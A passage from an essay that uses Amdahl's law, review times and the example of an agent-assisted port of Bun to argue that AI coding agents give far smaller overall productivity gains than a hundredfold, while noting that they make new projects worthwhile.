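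Each attempt takes 26 minutes including the review. If the programmer keeps asking for new attempts until one is right, she needs two on average, or 52 minutes. The real advantage is therefore 120 / 52, or about 2.3, not 20. A model that wrote the code instantly would raise the advantage only to 3, because two reviews take 40 minutes.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, that the review always catches a wrong answer, and that good and bad attempts take equally long to review. The independence assumption favors the agent, because an agent that fails a task once often fails it every time, as METR found with GPT-5. If the programmer gives up on the agent after one failure and does the task herself, the average is 6 + 20 + 60 = 86 minutes, and the advantage falls to 1.4.

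A wrong answer may instead be obvious in seconds, in which case a better agent would help a lot. If the agent always succeeded, the task would take 26 minutes, a 4.6-fold gain. Any further gain would have to come mainly from shortening the review. A hundredfold gain on this task would require the agent's work and the review together to take no more than 72 seconds.

By Amdahl's law, if tasks like this one make up 30% of a programmer's work and get done 2.3 times as fast, as in this result, total output rises by roughly 20%.

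### Faster review and new projects

A supporter of the hundredfold claim can reply that agents now also run tests, review changes and investigate failures, so it is wrong to treat 70% of the job as untouched.

The Bun port supports this reply. Reading a million new lines at one line per second would take a person 35 eight-hour days, so Sumner couldn't have reviewed everything himself and finished in 11 days. Instead, two agents reviewed each translated file. He read a lot of the code, but mainly checked whether the reviewing agents were catching mistakes and changed their instructions when they weren't. The 20 minutes of human review per task in the calculation above can therefore shrink to almost nothing when the tests are very good.

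Under Amdahl's law, the remaining work still limits the overall speedup. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time and becomes a hundred times as fast, while review and testing take another 30% and become five times as fast. The other 40% goes to finding out what users need, agreeing on a design and similar work. If that part takes as long as before, the whole job gets done 2.2 times as fast. If AI makes that part twice as fast, the whole job gets done 3.8 times as fast. Even with instant coding, review and testing, a hundredfold gain would require people to do the remaining work 40 times as fast.

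This part of the job can be very small in a translation project, because the old program has already settled most of the questions. But Dogan's colleagues had spent a year considering different designs without all agreeing on one. A faster coding agent could have built each design for them to compare, which might well have shortened the discussion, but the team would still have had to choose.

Faster coding also makes new projects worthwhile, which a comparison of speeds on a fixed task leaves out. Sumner says his team would never have done the port by hand, because it would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes. The realistic alternative was to keep repairing the Zig version. Lütke's "implausible tasks" sound like similar projects.

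For such projects, the labour saved is a poor measure of the benefit. Suppose the port was worth $400,000 to Bun's owner, and doing it by hand would have cost $495,000 plus a year's delay, so nobody would have done it that way. With agents it costs $165,000, and the owner gains $235,000 that it would not have had without them. The ratio of 97 doesn't measure this gain, because the agents would have been just as fast if the port had been worth nothing.
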